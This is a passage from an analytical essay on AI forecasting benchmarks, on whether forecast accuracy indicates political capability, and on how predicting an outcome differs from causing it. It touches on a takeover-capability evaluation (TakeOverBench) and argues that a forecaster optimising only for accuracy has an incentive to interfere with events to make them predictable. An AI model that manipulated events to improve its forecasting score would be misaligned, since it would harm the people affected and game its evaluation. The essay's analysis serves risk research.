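Good Judgment also doubts that market questions test judgement as much as the Institute suggests. Two of the Institute's own example questions are whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds questions about casualty counts and commodity prices. These examples fit the subject estimates above and are a good reason not to treat even the market half as a test of political understanding.

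Some superforecasters also worried that an AI system will eventually beat a fixed human score by chance, because new systems enter every two weeks. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports this worry from a survey by the Institute. A new round of human forecasts would address several of these concerns. The Institute planned one for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

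### What the crowd forecast is worth

Good Judgment's remaining objection is that the top systems might just be repeating the market prices in their prompts. Bastani and colleagues had already found GPT-4.5 doing this. Its forecasts correlated with the prices at 0.994, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), by a pseudonymous forum author, covers the whole ForecastBench leaderboard, reanalysing more than 400,000 resolved forecasts with the benchmark's published data and code. Of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price. None was significantly more accurate after Dominus corrected for the likelihood that some of 527 tests would look impressive by luck.

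ForecastBench's adjusted score uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer than the one in the prompt and a little more accurate. The comparison is therefore slightly harsher than Dominus implies by describing the 442 as losing to the price they were shown. The conclusion still holds against the older price, though by a smaller margin. Dominus calculates what a forecaster would score by copying that price, and 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard (75%) did no better.

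The table gives scores on market questions in August 2026, using the Brier Index, the 0–100 scale that Kučinskas and colleagues introduced.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Answering 50% every time | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (July 2024) | 75.6 |
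| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

ForecastBench runs its baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without it, so the second and third rows are a fair comparison. Seeing the price raised these models from almost no measurable skill to a respectable score, but they would have scored even better by copying it.

The 51.5 probably understates what the models could do by themselves, because these runs used simple prompts without access to news, and questions about current events are hard to answer without recent information. But the experiment does show that nearly all of the models' 18-point lead over answering 50% every time came from the price.

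TakeOverBench's headline figures use runs in which models were given the crowd forecast, which weakens them as a gauge of political skill. All the questions that ForecastBench classes as politics and governance are market questions, so the models had the crowd's answer to the questions most relevant to politics. If such a model gives a sensible probability that a government will fall, the evaluator may be measuring the political knowledge of people on Polymarket. Scores from the Baseline leaderboard would avoid this problem, but the models there can't read the news, so they aren't realistic political actors. A better measure would be how much a system with full access to information improves on the market price.

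By that measure, Cassi and the superforecasters do seem to add something to the market's forecasts. Dominus gives p-values against the market of 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters. Neither result is significant after correction for 527 tests, but Dominus argues that the correction is unnecessary because the Institute and Good Judgment had singled out these two before the analysis. That is reasonable, though the superforecasters' result rests on only 57 questions. The superforecasters saw the market prices too, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right".

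Dominus also found that the published index drifts even when nobody changes a forecast. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because the index adds the average difficulty of all market questions back to each forecaster's adjusted score, and the newer questions were harder. Changes in these figures over time are therefore not a reliable measure of changes in capability.

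### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus avoids the frozen human baseline by having people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, 173 bots, most of them from outside developers, competed in a Metaculus tournament of 297 questions. Ten of the site's Pro Forecasters, who have top records there, answered 99 of the questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using only the questions that the Pros did not answer, so that a bot could not get onto the team through lucky forecasts on the 99 questions used to compare the teams. It then pooled each team's forecasts, taking the median for yes-or-no questions.

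On a yes-or-no question, the teams' head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the true outcome to the Pros' probability for it. A score of zero means the teams are level, and a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the true outcome about 82% of the probability that the Pros gave it.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question | 95% confidence interval |
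|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero (p = 0.935) |

*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of Metaculus's research, gives the intervals for the first four seasons. The Pros won three of those seasons by a statistically significant margin, and the bots showed no clear improvement. The gap then nearly closed between mid-2025 and spring 2026. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the further change from spring to summer is too small to distinguish from chance.

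In spring the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins tended to be larger. The individual rankings favour humans more than the team scores do. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Adding more bots to the team lowered its score, and all 274 summer bots together scored −12.08.

Metaculus also runs a seasonal Cup open to everyone. In summer 2025, a simple bot that Metaculus had built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th out of 551. A year later, companies were building far more elaborate systems that guide a model through a long research process, as *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes. One of these, from the company Preseen, came third in the spring 2026 Cup. In September, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that an AI had won the Cup for the first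 time.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) notes that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup in late August, including first. Robert de Neufville, a political scientist and forecaster who works with Preseen, calls such placings "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests. With hundreds of entrants, the winner of any one season needs luck as well as skill, but bots would be unlikely to take five of the top ten places if they were still far behind humans.

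### How the results fit together

Some AI systems match superforecasters, but most entries can't beat a market price, and professionals still slightly outperform bots. These findings seem to conflict mostly because they group the best systems with the rest.

ForecastBench's parity result comes from a handful of specially built systems, and Metaculus's near-tie comes from the ten best of hundreds of bots. Many of Dominus's 442 entries are ordinary models with simple prompts. Cassi's system ranks near the top in both contests, so its ForecastBench score is unlikely to be just a product of that test's statistics. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, good software around a model improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the model itself. An evaluator who tests a new model with a plain prompt may therefore underestimate how well a determined user could forecast with it.

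The contests also use different standards. Beating the market is harder than beating most people, because a market price already combines many people's information. On ForecastBench, even superforecasters only narrowly beat the market. A system could therefore match superforecasters while improving only a little on the market, and the best systems seem to have been roughly at this level in mid-2026.

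Alexander reports that the founder of one start-up told him its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. If that is accurate, some private systems may be much better than anything on the public leaderboards. But people whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it, and trading profits can come from speed or from markets that few others watch.

The best AI forecasters have probably caught up with individual superforecasters and are about level with small teams of them. A meaningful lead would refute Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction, but neither test shows one. The prediction has held so far, though AI forecasters are much closer to refuting it than they were in 2025.

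### Political questions alone

The reported results of these contests don't compare AI systems with top humans on political questions alone. Politics, geopolitics and elections are three of the seventeen subjects in Metaculus's tournament, and its examples of typical questions are about Tesla's car deliveries and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing. In the spring results, which Metaculus breaks down by question format, the bots did somewhat worse than the Pros on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and better on numerical ones (3.47), but the samples were small.

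The most purely political result does not involve AI. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares superforecasters with Polymarket on 16 US Senate races, using forecasts from the day before the election. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.086 and Polymarket's was 0.101, assuming that the Democrat won in Alaska, where the race was still too close to call. If the Republican won, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130.

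Sixteen races on one night are weaker evidence than sixteen independent ones, because races in the same election tend to swing together. The superforecasters were more confident than the market that Democrats would win in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and all three did, but this may be closer to one good call about the national mood than to three separate ones. Iowa alone, where the superforecasters gave the winner 52% and Polymarket gave him 43%, accounts for about two-fifths of their lead over the market. The result does suggest that good forecasters can improve on the market price in elections, as they did on ForecastBench.

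The closest thing to a political comparison that includes AI is a Financial Times test on decisions by the US Federal Reserve, which depend on a small committee of officials. According to Good Judgment's summary, the AI system only matched the market, and for one meeting it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its main example is September 2025, when they put the chance of a cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but both had given it a high probability, so the result is weak evidence of who understood the committee better.

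De Neufville, one of the few people to give a direct opinion on AI and political questions, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best humans on "social and political questions". He now thinks they are close. His explanation bears on whether the scores show political skill. He believes human forecasters use judgement partly as a shortcut, because they lack time for a full analysis, and that AI systems can do the analysis instead. Preseen's system, for example, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

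If he is right, an AI system can match a superforecaster's score on political questions in a different way. A person who predicts an Ethiopian election well may understand the parties and their leaders, which would also help in dealing with them. A system that found the results in a PDF before most people had looked has shown that it can research quickly and thoroughly. That skill is also valuable to a political actor, but it is not the social modelling that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind.

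### How much room is left at the top

Chance causes the irreducible error that Kapoor and Narayanan describe, and this error sets a minimum for the average Brier score. If *p* is the best probability that the available evidence allows, the minimum is *p*(1 − *p*), and a forecast that differs from *p* adds the square of the difference.

Differences in skill barely change the score near the floor. In a set of questions where the best possible probability is always 80% or 20%, the floor is 0.16.

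| Typical distance from the best possible forecast | Brier score | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 0.170 | 58.8 |
| 5 percentage points | 0.1625 | 59.7 |
| None | 0.160 | 60.0 |

The highest expected score on these questions is 60 out of 100. Reducing a forecaster's error from ten percentage points to five raises its expected score by 0.9 index points, and eliminating the remaining error adds only 0.3. Two systems might therefore differ greatly in how well they understand a country's politics and still get nearly the same score. If AI forecasters are close to this maximum, a measure of political strategy that uses their scores will level off even if their political skill keeps improving.

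People disagree about how close they are. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks the floor may be near. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander's reply to him on Astral Codex Ten, describes the evidence. For American football, markets were only about 3% more accurate than a simple model that used home advantage and each team's record. For film revenue, they were about 6% more accurate than a model that used the number of screens and the volume of web searches. If thousands of people with money at stake can barely improve on a crude formula, perhaps most of the remaining error is due to chance.

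Alexander objects that sport is a special case, because leagues use salary caps and draft systems to keep matches close. Reeves and his co-authors had anticipated this and looked separately at games between winning and losing teams, where the markets still had only a small advantage. Alexander isn't convinced, because the Metaculus data look so different. The Pros' Brier score there is about 0.13 better than that of a forecaster who always says 50%, compared with a gap of 0.04 for the football markets.

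That is good evidence that world events are more predictable than football, but it measures only how much uncertainty forecasters have already removed, not how much more they could remove. Alexander also describes the Metaculus questions as mostly geopolitical, which seems inconsistent with Metaculus's own list of subjects.

He thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best humans, and he offers three guesses at where it might stop, on a scale where an average person scores 0, professional superforecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100.

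- If AI improves on the best humans by as much as markets improved on simple models in Reeves's study, it reaches 56.
- If it improves on Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team, by as much as Samotsvety improved on earlier superforecasters, it reaches 65.
- If the best humans are as far from perfect forecasting as chess champions seem to be from perfect chess, it reaches 85.

These estimates are rough. Alexander calls some of the inputs "napkin-math", partly done with AI help, and the comparison with chess is very loose. He estimates that if a good prediction market gives a 50% chance to an event that does later happen, the three imagined systems would give it 54%, 56% and 62% on average. Even his most optimistic figure is far from certainty, although a trader or a general might find those 12 extra points very valuable.

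Metaculus's next few seasons should help settle whether humans are near the limit of forecasting accuracy. If the bot team's score passes zero and keeps rising, humans were not near the limit. If it stays around zero while AI systems keep improving at other things, Reeves's view will look much stronger, and the forecasting score will no longer show whether those systems are getting better at politics.

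## The difference between predicting an outcome and changing it

Most people who use forecasts cannot control the events they want to know about. An importer cannot decide how a parliament votes, but a better forecast helps her prepare for the result. The value of that help is exactly related to the Brier score, but this relation no longer holds once the person with the forecast can influence the event.

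### What accuracy is worth to a bystander

Suppose the importer will lose money if the government loses a vote, because the currency will fall. Insurance against that loss costs a fraction *c* of it, and she thinks the government will lose the vote with probability *p*. Without insurance, her expected loss is *p* times the full loss, so she should insure whenever *p* is greater than *c*.

Somebody who knew the result in advance would pay *c* if the government was going to lose and nothing if it wasn't. The importer's regret is how much worse she does than that person. She can go wrong in two ways:

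- The government loses and she has no insurance, because *c* was above *p*. She loses 1 when she could have paid *c*, so her regret is 1 − *c*.
- The government wins and she has insurance, because *c* was below *p*. She has wasted *c*, so her regret is *c*.

Now imagine many importers with the same forecast, whose insurance costs range evenly from 0 to 1. If the government loses, their average regret is

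∫ₚ¹ (1 − *c*) d*c* = (1 − *p*)²/2.

If it wins, their average regret is

∫₀ᵖ *c* d*c* = *p*²/2.

The numerators are the squared errors from forecasting *p* when the event happens and when it doesn't, so average regret is half the Brier score.

The idea behind this result dates to 1989, when the statistician Mark Schervish showed that any scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts is equivalent to a collection of yes-or-no decisions like the importer's (*Learning Against Nature*, 2026). *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) omits the half from its statement of the theorem but includes it in the appendix proof. The formula in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (Sharma, 2026) also implies a half.

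The relation gives a rough idea of what forecasting skill is worth. If the true chance is 30% and the importers believe it is 50%, only those with costs between 30% and 50% of the loss make the wrong choice. They are a fifth of the group and overpay by an average of 10% of the loss, so the error costs the group an average of 2% of the loss per importer. By the same calculation, the 0.025 advantage that superforecasters had over the public on ForecastBench in 2024 is worth 1.25% of the amount at stake on each question.

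However, few people act on risk thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, and someone with a particular threshold may prefer the forecaster with the worse score. Flores and colleagues reproduce a simulated medical example in which a test that catches most cases but raises many false alarms has a worse Brier score (0.41) than a test that raises few false alarms but misses many cases (0.14). The first test is still more useful to a doctor who would treat any patient with at least a 5% risk. An embassy deciding whether to move its staff out before a possible coup is in a similar position, because a needless evacuation is much less harmful than being caught in the fighting.

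*Probability Contracts* (2026) found that, for language models too, a forecasting method with an equal or better accuracy score can lead to worse decisions. Averaging two of a model's forecasts gives an expected Brier score at least as good as choosing one of them at random. But in 3 of the 20 combinations of model and cost tested, the average led to worse decisions.

The derivation also assumes that the importer's action does not change the event's probability. Sharma makes a similar assumption explicit by varying only the costs and holding the distribution of events fixed. The assumption is reasonable for insurance, because an importer's decision to buy it does not change how legislators vote.

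### When the forecaster can act

Suppose an analyst and a lobbyist both correctly estimate a 30% chance that the government will lose a vote. Each then has an expected Brier score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. But the lobbyist also knows which legislators are wavering and what would win them over, and by approaching them she could raise the chance of a government defeat to 60%. By Dahl's measure, her influence on the vote is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, while the analyst's is zero.

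The lobbyist's knowledge may be worth much more than accuracy. At a 30% chance, the importers' average regret is half of 0.21, so perfect foresight would save them only 10.5% of the loss on average. If the government's defeat is worth as much to the lobbyist as the full loss, raising the chance of defeat by 30 points is worth 30% of that amount, minus the cost of lobbying.

Using this knowledge makes her forecasting score worse. If she lobbies and correctly raises her forecast to 60%, her expected score goes from 0.21 to 0.24, because a 60% event is harder to predict than a 30% one. If she submitted her 30% forecast before lobbying, her expected score is 0.33. The analyst's also rises to 0.33 if he hears nothing about the lobbying and stays at 30%. An evaluator who collected both forecasts before the lobbying would therefore give the two observers the same score, although only she could change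 the vote.

### Three different probabilities

A forecasting question can ask for three different probabilities. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, separate them with notation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl made standard:

- P(*Y*) is the probability that *Y* will happen, which is what most tournament questions ask for.
- P(*Y* | *X*) is a conditional forecast, the probability of *Y* in cases where *X* also happens for whatever reason.
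- P(*Y* | do(*X*)) is a causal forecast, the probability of *Y* if someone steps in and makes *X* happen.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) illustrates the difference between the last two. Suppose someone asks in 2025 whether the American economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The answer could be yes even if Democrats do the economy no harm, because a bad economy in 2026 would help them win and might continue into 2027.

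In a hypothetical example, the economy has a 50% chance of being bad before the election. The Democrats have a 75% chance of winning if it is bad and a 25% chance if it is good. Whoever wins, a bad economy has an 80% chance of being bad the following year, and a good one has a 20% chance of turning bad.

| Question | Chance of a bad economy in 2027 |
|---|---|
| What will happen? | 50% |
| What will happen if the Democrats win? | 65% |
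| What will happen if they lose? | 35% |
| What would happen if somebody made them win? | 50% |

The 30-point gap between the second and third rows comes entirely from the earlier state of the economy. If *z* stands for that state, the conditional and causal forecasts are

P(*Y* | *X*) = Σ P(*Y* | *X*, *z*) P(*z* | *X*)

P(*Y* | do(*X*)) = Σ P(*Y* | *X*, *z*) P(*z*).

The conditional and causal forecasts differ only in how much weight they give to each state of the economy. The conditional forecast gives a bad economy a weight of 75%, because that is how often the economy was already bad when the Democrats won. The causal forecast gives it 50%, because making the Democrats win would not change what the economy was like beforehand.

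This distinction also explains why Dahl's chameleon, a senator who guesses which side will win and votes with it, gets a perfect score for influence. The score is the difference between the conditional probabilities that a bill passes given that he votes for it and given that he votes against it. If it used the probabilities that the bill would pass if he were made to vote each way, it would be close to zero, because switching his vote would change only one vote. Dahl's measure of influence is therefore best understood as a difference between two causal forecasts.

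A conditional forecast can answer the question well and still mislead. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, gives an example in *Introducing Decision Forecasts*. It asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an AI-caused disaster with over $1 billion in damage. The model gave 62% if the United States passed a law before the end of 2026 pausing the training of the most advanced AI systems, and 8% if it did not. A legislator might conclude that a pause makes disaster about eight times more likely.

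But Opus 5 gave such a law only a 1.5% chance, on the grounds that Congress would probably pass it only after a shock, which might well be the disaster itself. The author thinks the forecast was well reasoned and the question was at fault. A model could answer questions like this very accurately without helping a legislator decide how to vote.

### How well AI systems handle "if"

AI systems seem to be weaker at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. Alexander, who spoke to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the Institute tested models in about late 2025 and found they did significantly worse on conditional questions. The models seemed not to fully understand the conditions. The experts he interviewed thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions but expected it to improve gradually. They would not guess how it compared with an average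 smart person. The Institute is working on a better measurement.

Some companies that build AI forecasters already offer conditional forecasts. To produce causal forecasts, the experts suggested combining many conditional forecasts, each for a different set of background circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human forecaster but manageable for an AI system. Alexander says at least one company does something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works.

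This is the same calculation as the formula for P(*Y* | do(*X*)), and it works only if the forecaster holds the right variables fixed, which requires some understanding of the causes. If she leaves out a common cause, such as a war that hurts both the president's party and the economy, some of the misleading correlation remains. Adding variables can also make the estimate worse. If she holds business confidence after the election fixed, she removes one of the ways the result could affect the economy.

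FutureSearch uses a simpler method, telling its forecaster to imagine being in the room with the decision-maker and to let everyone else react realistically to each option. The company thinks this works when one specific person is deciding, that person supplies the context, and the decision is soon and hard to reverse. Grant-making usually meets all four conditions. The company's evidence is that the model's reasoning looks like a good human adviser's, which is much weaker than evidence that the model correctly predicts the effects of decisions.

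Many political decisions don't meet these conditions. A law usually takes a whole legislature many months to pass, and the next legislature can repeal it. But a lobbyist's decision to approach a particular legislator tomorrow fits the conditions quite well. Causal forecasts may therefore be more reliable for an actor's own actions, which political capability depends on, than for large questions of policy.

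### Replaying a simulated world

Nobody can observe both what happened after a decision and what would have happened without it. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock gives the example of the Soviet Union's collapse. American conservatives said afterwards that Ronald Reagan had won the Cold War, while liberals said that the Soviet economy was failing anyway. Both claims depend on how history would have gone under a different president, so events could not prove either side wrong.

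IARPA, the US intelligence research agency that sponsored the tournaments where superforecasters became known, tried to address this problem with a programme on counterfactual forecasting, which means judging what would have happened in different circumstances. The programme description, *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, notes that organisations rely on such judgements when they draw lessons from their failures, and that little research had measured whether the judgements were accurate.

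IARPA's FOCUS programme tested people on simulated worlds, including the strategy game Civilization 5. Tetlock explains that the game has chance events and long chains of consequences, as real history does, but researchers can check what would have happened if events had gone differently. IARPA reports that hundreds of people made predictions and that the programme improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but its summary gives no accuracy figures. Tetlock calls it a "leap of faith" to expect people who get better at reasoning about a game to get better at reasoning about the real world.

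The Forecasting Research Institute is doing something similar with AI systems. Lee and colleagues use Freeciv, a free game modelled on the Civilization series. They let computer players run each game to turn 60 and give the AI system a report on every civilisation's cities, money, technology and territory. The system answers questions about what happens between turns 90 and 270. For a causal question, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing and let the copy continue.

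The ordinary questions were hard. Among nine models the researchers examined closely, Brier scores ranged from 0.220, the best, for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, to 0.313. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. Models that did well on ForecastBench's dataset questions tended to do better on these questions too, with a rank correlation of 0.43 across 30 models.

Lee and colleagues have tried two interventions so far, switching a civilisation's government to a republic and giving it 500 gold. For all nine models and both interventions, telling the model about the change brought its forecasts closer, on average, to what happened in the changed game. This is encouraging, but the test is an easy one. Some of the benchmark's questions are about how much money a civilisation will have, and a model needs little understanding of causes to raise its estimate after being told about 500 extra gold.

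In a further check, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.169 with no condition, 0.165 with a condition that changed nothing, and 0.360 when the condition was the switch to a republic (lower is better). The model clearly reacted to the content of the condition, but 0.360 is much worse than always answering 50%. The average improvement could still hold if forecasts made without knowledge of the switch were even less accurate in the changed game.

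The researchers describe these tests as demonstrations. They have not yet released questions that measure ordinary conditional forecasts in Freeciv, so nobody can use the game to see whether models confuse these with causal forecasts. Each question also depends on a single continuation of the game, so chance can be mistaken for a causal effect. Lee and colleagues suggest replaying each situation many times. They also warn that the game's rule-based opponents do not adapt as people would.

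These causal questions test only part of what the lobbyist can do. The researchers choose the intervention and carry it out, so the model only has to predict the result. The lobbyist had to work out which legislators to approach, and she would still have to persuade them. An evaluator could get closer to her task by letting the model choose among many possible changes to a saved game and measuring how much its choice helped.

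The Freeciv games also revealed a weakness that the Brier score does not measure. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models for a range of possible values as well as yes-or-no forecasts. More capable models had better Brier scores, but their ranges were worse at the longest horizon because they recognised accelerating growth and extended it too far. The more capable models also did worse in the paper's simulated epidemics, where a public-health intervention ended the growth.

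When forecasting Brazilian prices for the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stop the inflation but still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high. Turning points such as currency reforms often result from somebody's decision, so a forecaster who handles them badly may be missing the part of events that political actors control.

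### When power produces accuracy

An actor with enough power over an event can predict it well without any special insight. Suppose the lobbyist becomes party leader and can give her chosen outcome of the vote a 95% probability. Her expected Brier score is then 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, far better than the 0.21 she expected as an outsider. A superforecaster who knows that she controls the vote, but not which outcome she will choose, can do no better than forecast 50% and score 0.25.

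In April 2017, British Prime Minister Theresa May could predict an early general election better than any superforecaster because she was about to call for one. She had no such advantage in predicting the result. She expected to increase her majority, but her party lost it.

Politicians' positions could therefore explain a correlation between their influence and their accuracy. The models on ForecastBench don't have this advantage, since they cannot move share prices or start riots. But if a government relied on an AI system to help make its decisions, the system might score better on questions about that government without becoming any better at forecasting.

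This also gives a forecaster who wants a good score a reason to interfere. Near-certain events are the easiest to score well on, so the lobbyist could improve her score by pushing the chance of defeat from 30% to 5%, even though she wants the government to lose. A forecaster who cared only about accuracy would push events in whichever direction made them more predictable.

### What forecasting and influence have in common

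The best argument for a connection is that the same knowledge can help with both tasks. If the lobbyist knows that six legislators are afraid of losing their seats, she can better estimate the chance of a defeat, and she knows whom to approach. Alexander claims more broadly on Astral Codex Ten that an AI system much better than today's prediction markets would also be better at "crafting good policy" and at noticing dangers that nobody had thought to ask about. He offers no evidence, but the claim would make sense if the system's accuracy came from understanding causes.

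However, a forecast can be accurate without a causal model. The analyst might have reached 30% by noting that governments lose three in ten votes of this kind. Someone with a good causal model of a parliament can work out both the chance of a defeat and ways to change it, but nobody can identify the six legislators from the 30% figure alone. Tetlock said in a 2015 class that forecasting tournaments were at least two-thirds short of a method that could guide policy precisely (Edge, 2015).

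In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, expert human forecasters examined the reasoning of leading AI systems and found that the systems' main strategic failures were in judging the incentives of political and business leaders and whether those leaders would do what they had announced. A lobbyist needs to judge both well. If future systems become more accurate by overcoming this weakness, the improvement will be better evidence of political skill than their current scores, which they achieved despite it.

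### Models built for both purposes

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, has spent decades building models that are supposed to predict political bargaining and help clients change its outcome. In the subtitle of his 2009 book, *The Predictioneer's Game*, he promises to help readers "see and shape the future". Experts on each dispute supply the models' main inputs: who the players are, what each one wants, how much influence each has and how much each cares about the issue (which he calls salience).

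A weighted average is the simplest way to turn these inputs into a forecast. In this hypothetical tax dispute, 0 means no increase and 100 means the largest increase proposed.

| Player | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight (influence × salience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance minister | 20 | 80 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Governing party's legislators | 70 | 50 | 0.8 | 40 |
| Trade unions | 90 | 40 | 0.5 | 20 |

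The forecast is the weighted average, 54. If a lobbyist got the unions to care twice as much, their weight would rise to 40 and the forecast would rise to 60. The same inputs can therefore be used to predict the outcome and to suggest how to change it.

In Bueno de Mesquita's more elaborate models, each simulated player estimates what it would gain by challenging each of the others, and the players make offers and change their positions over several rounds. He can rerun a model with different inputs to see whom a client should approach, or which opening position would lead to a better deal.

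His best-known success is a 1984 forecast that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would lead Iran after Ayatollah Khomeini. When Khomeini died in 1989, Khamenei became supreme leader and Rafsanjani president. Stanley Feder of the CIA, which used an early version of the model, provided more systematic evidence. Feder reported in 1995 that the model and the agency's analysts were right about equally often in general terms, but the model predicted the exact outcome about twice as often.

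Critics object that much of this record comes from secret or commercial work that outsiders cannot check. Bueno de Mesquita also withheld some details of the early model, and other researchers had to reconstruct it from his publications. Some of the accuracy may be due to the experts who supply the inputs. In a comparison published in 2006, covering more than 150 disputed issues in European Union law-making, his older model predicted worse than a weighted average like the one above. He introduced a new model in 2011 and reported that it beat its competitors in most tests on European data.

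All these tests concern prediction. There is much less evidence about whether the models' advice changes outcomes, because when a client follows the advice and gets a good deal, nobody sees the deal the client would have got without it. The model's estimate of the effect depends on assumptions about how the other players will react. In the tax example, the finance minister might notice the unions' campaign and care more about the tax as a result. If his salience rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the forecast would fall from 60 to about 53, slightly below its level before the lobbyist acted.

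## Whether accurate forecasters are influential among humans

If forecasting and influence draw on some of the same knowledge, people who forecast well should tend to be influential. A direct test would check whether people who score higher on questions about world events also do more to change what others do. Nobody seems to have run one. Researchers have studied accurate forecasters without measuring their influence, and influential people whose accuracy they could judge only roughly or only on a narrow task. The evidence for a link is better where people were predicting those around them than where they were predicting distant events.

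### Famous experts

The best-known evidence comes from Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, and it runs against a link between forecasting accuracy and influence. According to the Journal of Accountancy, Tetlock recruited 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and they answered 82,361 questions. Collins describes the usual format, in which an expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Someone with no idea would give each outcome a third of the points.

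On average, the experts did only slightly better than chance. Tetlock and Gardner explain in *Superforecasting* that the experts beat chance most easily on questions about the coming year and were close to guessing on questions three to five years ahead.

The better-known experts were less accurate. According to a summary from Marquette University Law School, doctorates, policy experience and access to classified information made almost no difference to accuracy. Tetlock also found that thinking style mattered, although the summary lists fame as the only consistent predictor. He called people who explain most events with one big idea hedgehogs, and people who draw on many smaller ideas foxes. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he says that hedgehogs made a disproportionate share of the most far-sighted predictions of the previous fifty years but were clearly less accurate than foxes on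 average.

Confidence may explain why fame and inaccuracy go together. Tetlock says in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton) that an expert who wants a lot of media attention should not be diffident. But overconfidence worsens a Brier score. Suppose two commentators each pick the right side of a yes-or-no question 70% of the time. The first always gives her pick a probability of 70%, for an expected score of 0.21. The second always gives his pick 95%, for an expected score of 0.27, which is worse than if he always answered 50%. By Tetlock's reasoning, the second would still get more media attention.

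Tetlock's result is therefore compatible with the idea that political knowledge brings influence. But it does suggest that admitting uncertainty, which improves Brier scores, can shrink a commentator's audience. In *Ditch the 'Experts'*, Colvin (2006) quotes Tetlock's view that experts, the media and the public may be stuck in a "symbiotic triangle", since confident predictions suit all of them. Causation could also run the other way, with fame making experts overconfident.

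Fame is a poor measure of political influence, because a famous commentator may only tell viewers what they already believe. Tetlock told WNYC Studios that hedgehogs typically belong to political or theoretical movements. This helps explain why wrong predictions do them little harm, since their allies value them for other reasons.

### The volunteers of the Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project, which produced the first superforecasters, studied accuracy in much more detail than Tetlock had before. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed 743 of its participants, who forecast 199 events over two years. The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Volunteers needed a degree and had to take about two hours of tests. The participants were 83%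 male, with an average age of 36.

The researchers used a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors on every possible answer, so the error on a yes-or-no question is counted twice. On this scale the average participant scored 0.30, while giving every answer the same probability would have scored 0.53. Skill was also stable, since the gap between the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, chosen after the first 25 questions had closed, lasted for the rest of the two years.

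The table shows how strongly several factors correlated with accuracy, with the signs reversed so that a positive number means better forecasts.

| Factor | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Intelligence (several tests combined) | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge (two tests combined) | 0.22 |
| Training in probabilistic reasoning | 0.17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |

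The strongest of these factors was working in a team, rather than any personal trait. The researchers assigned people to teams at random, so it is fair to conclude that teamwork improved their forecasts. After the first year, the project put its superforecasters into teams of their own. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy. Whether people called themselves foxes or hedgehogs made no significant difference this time, though a single self-rating question is a crude measure of thinking style.

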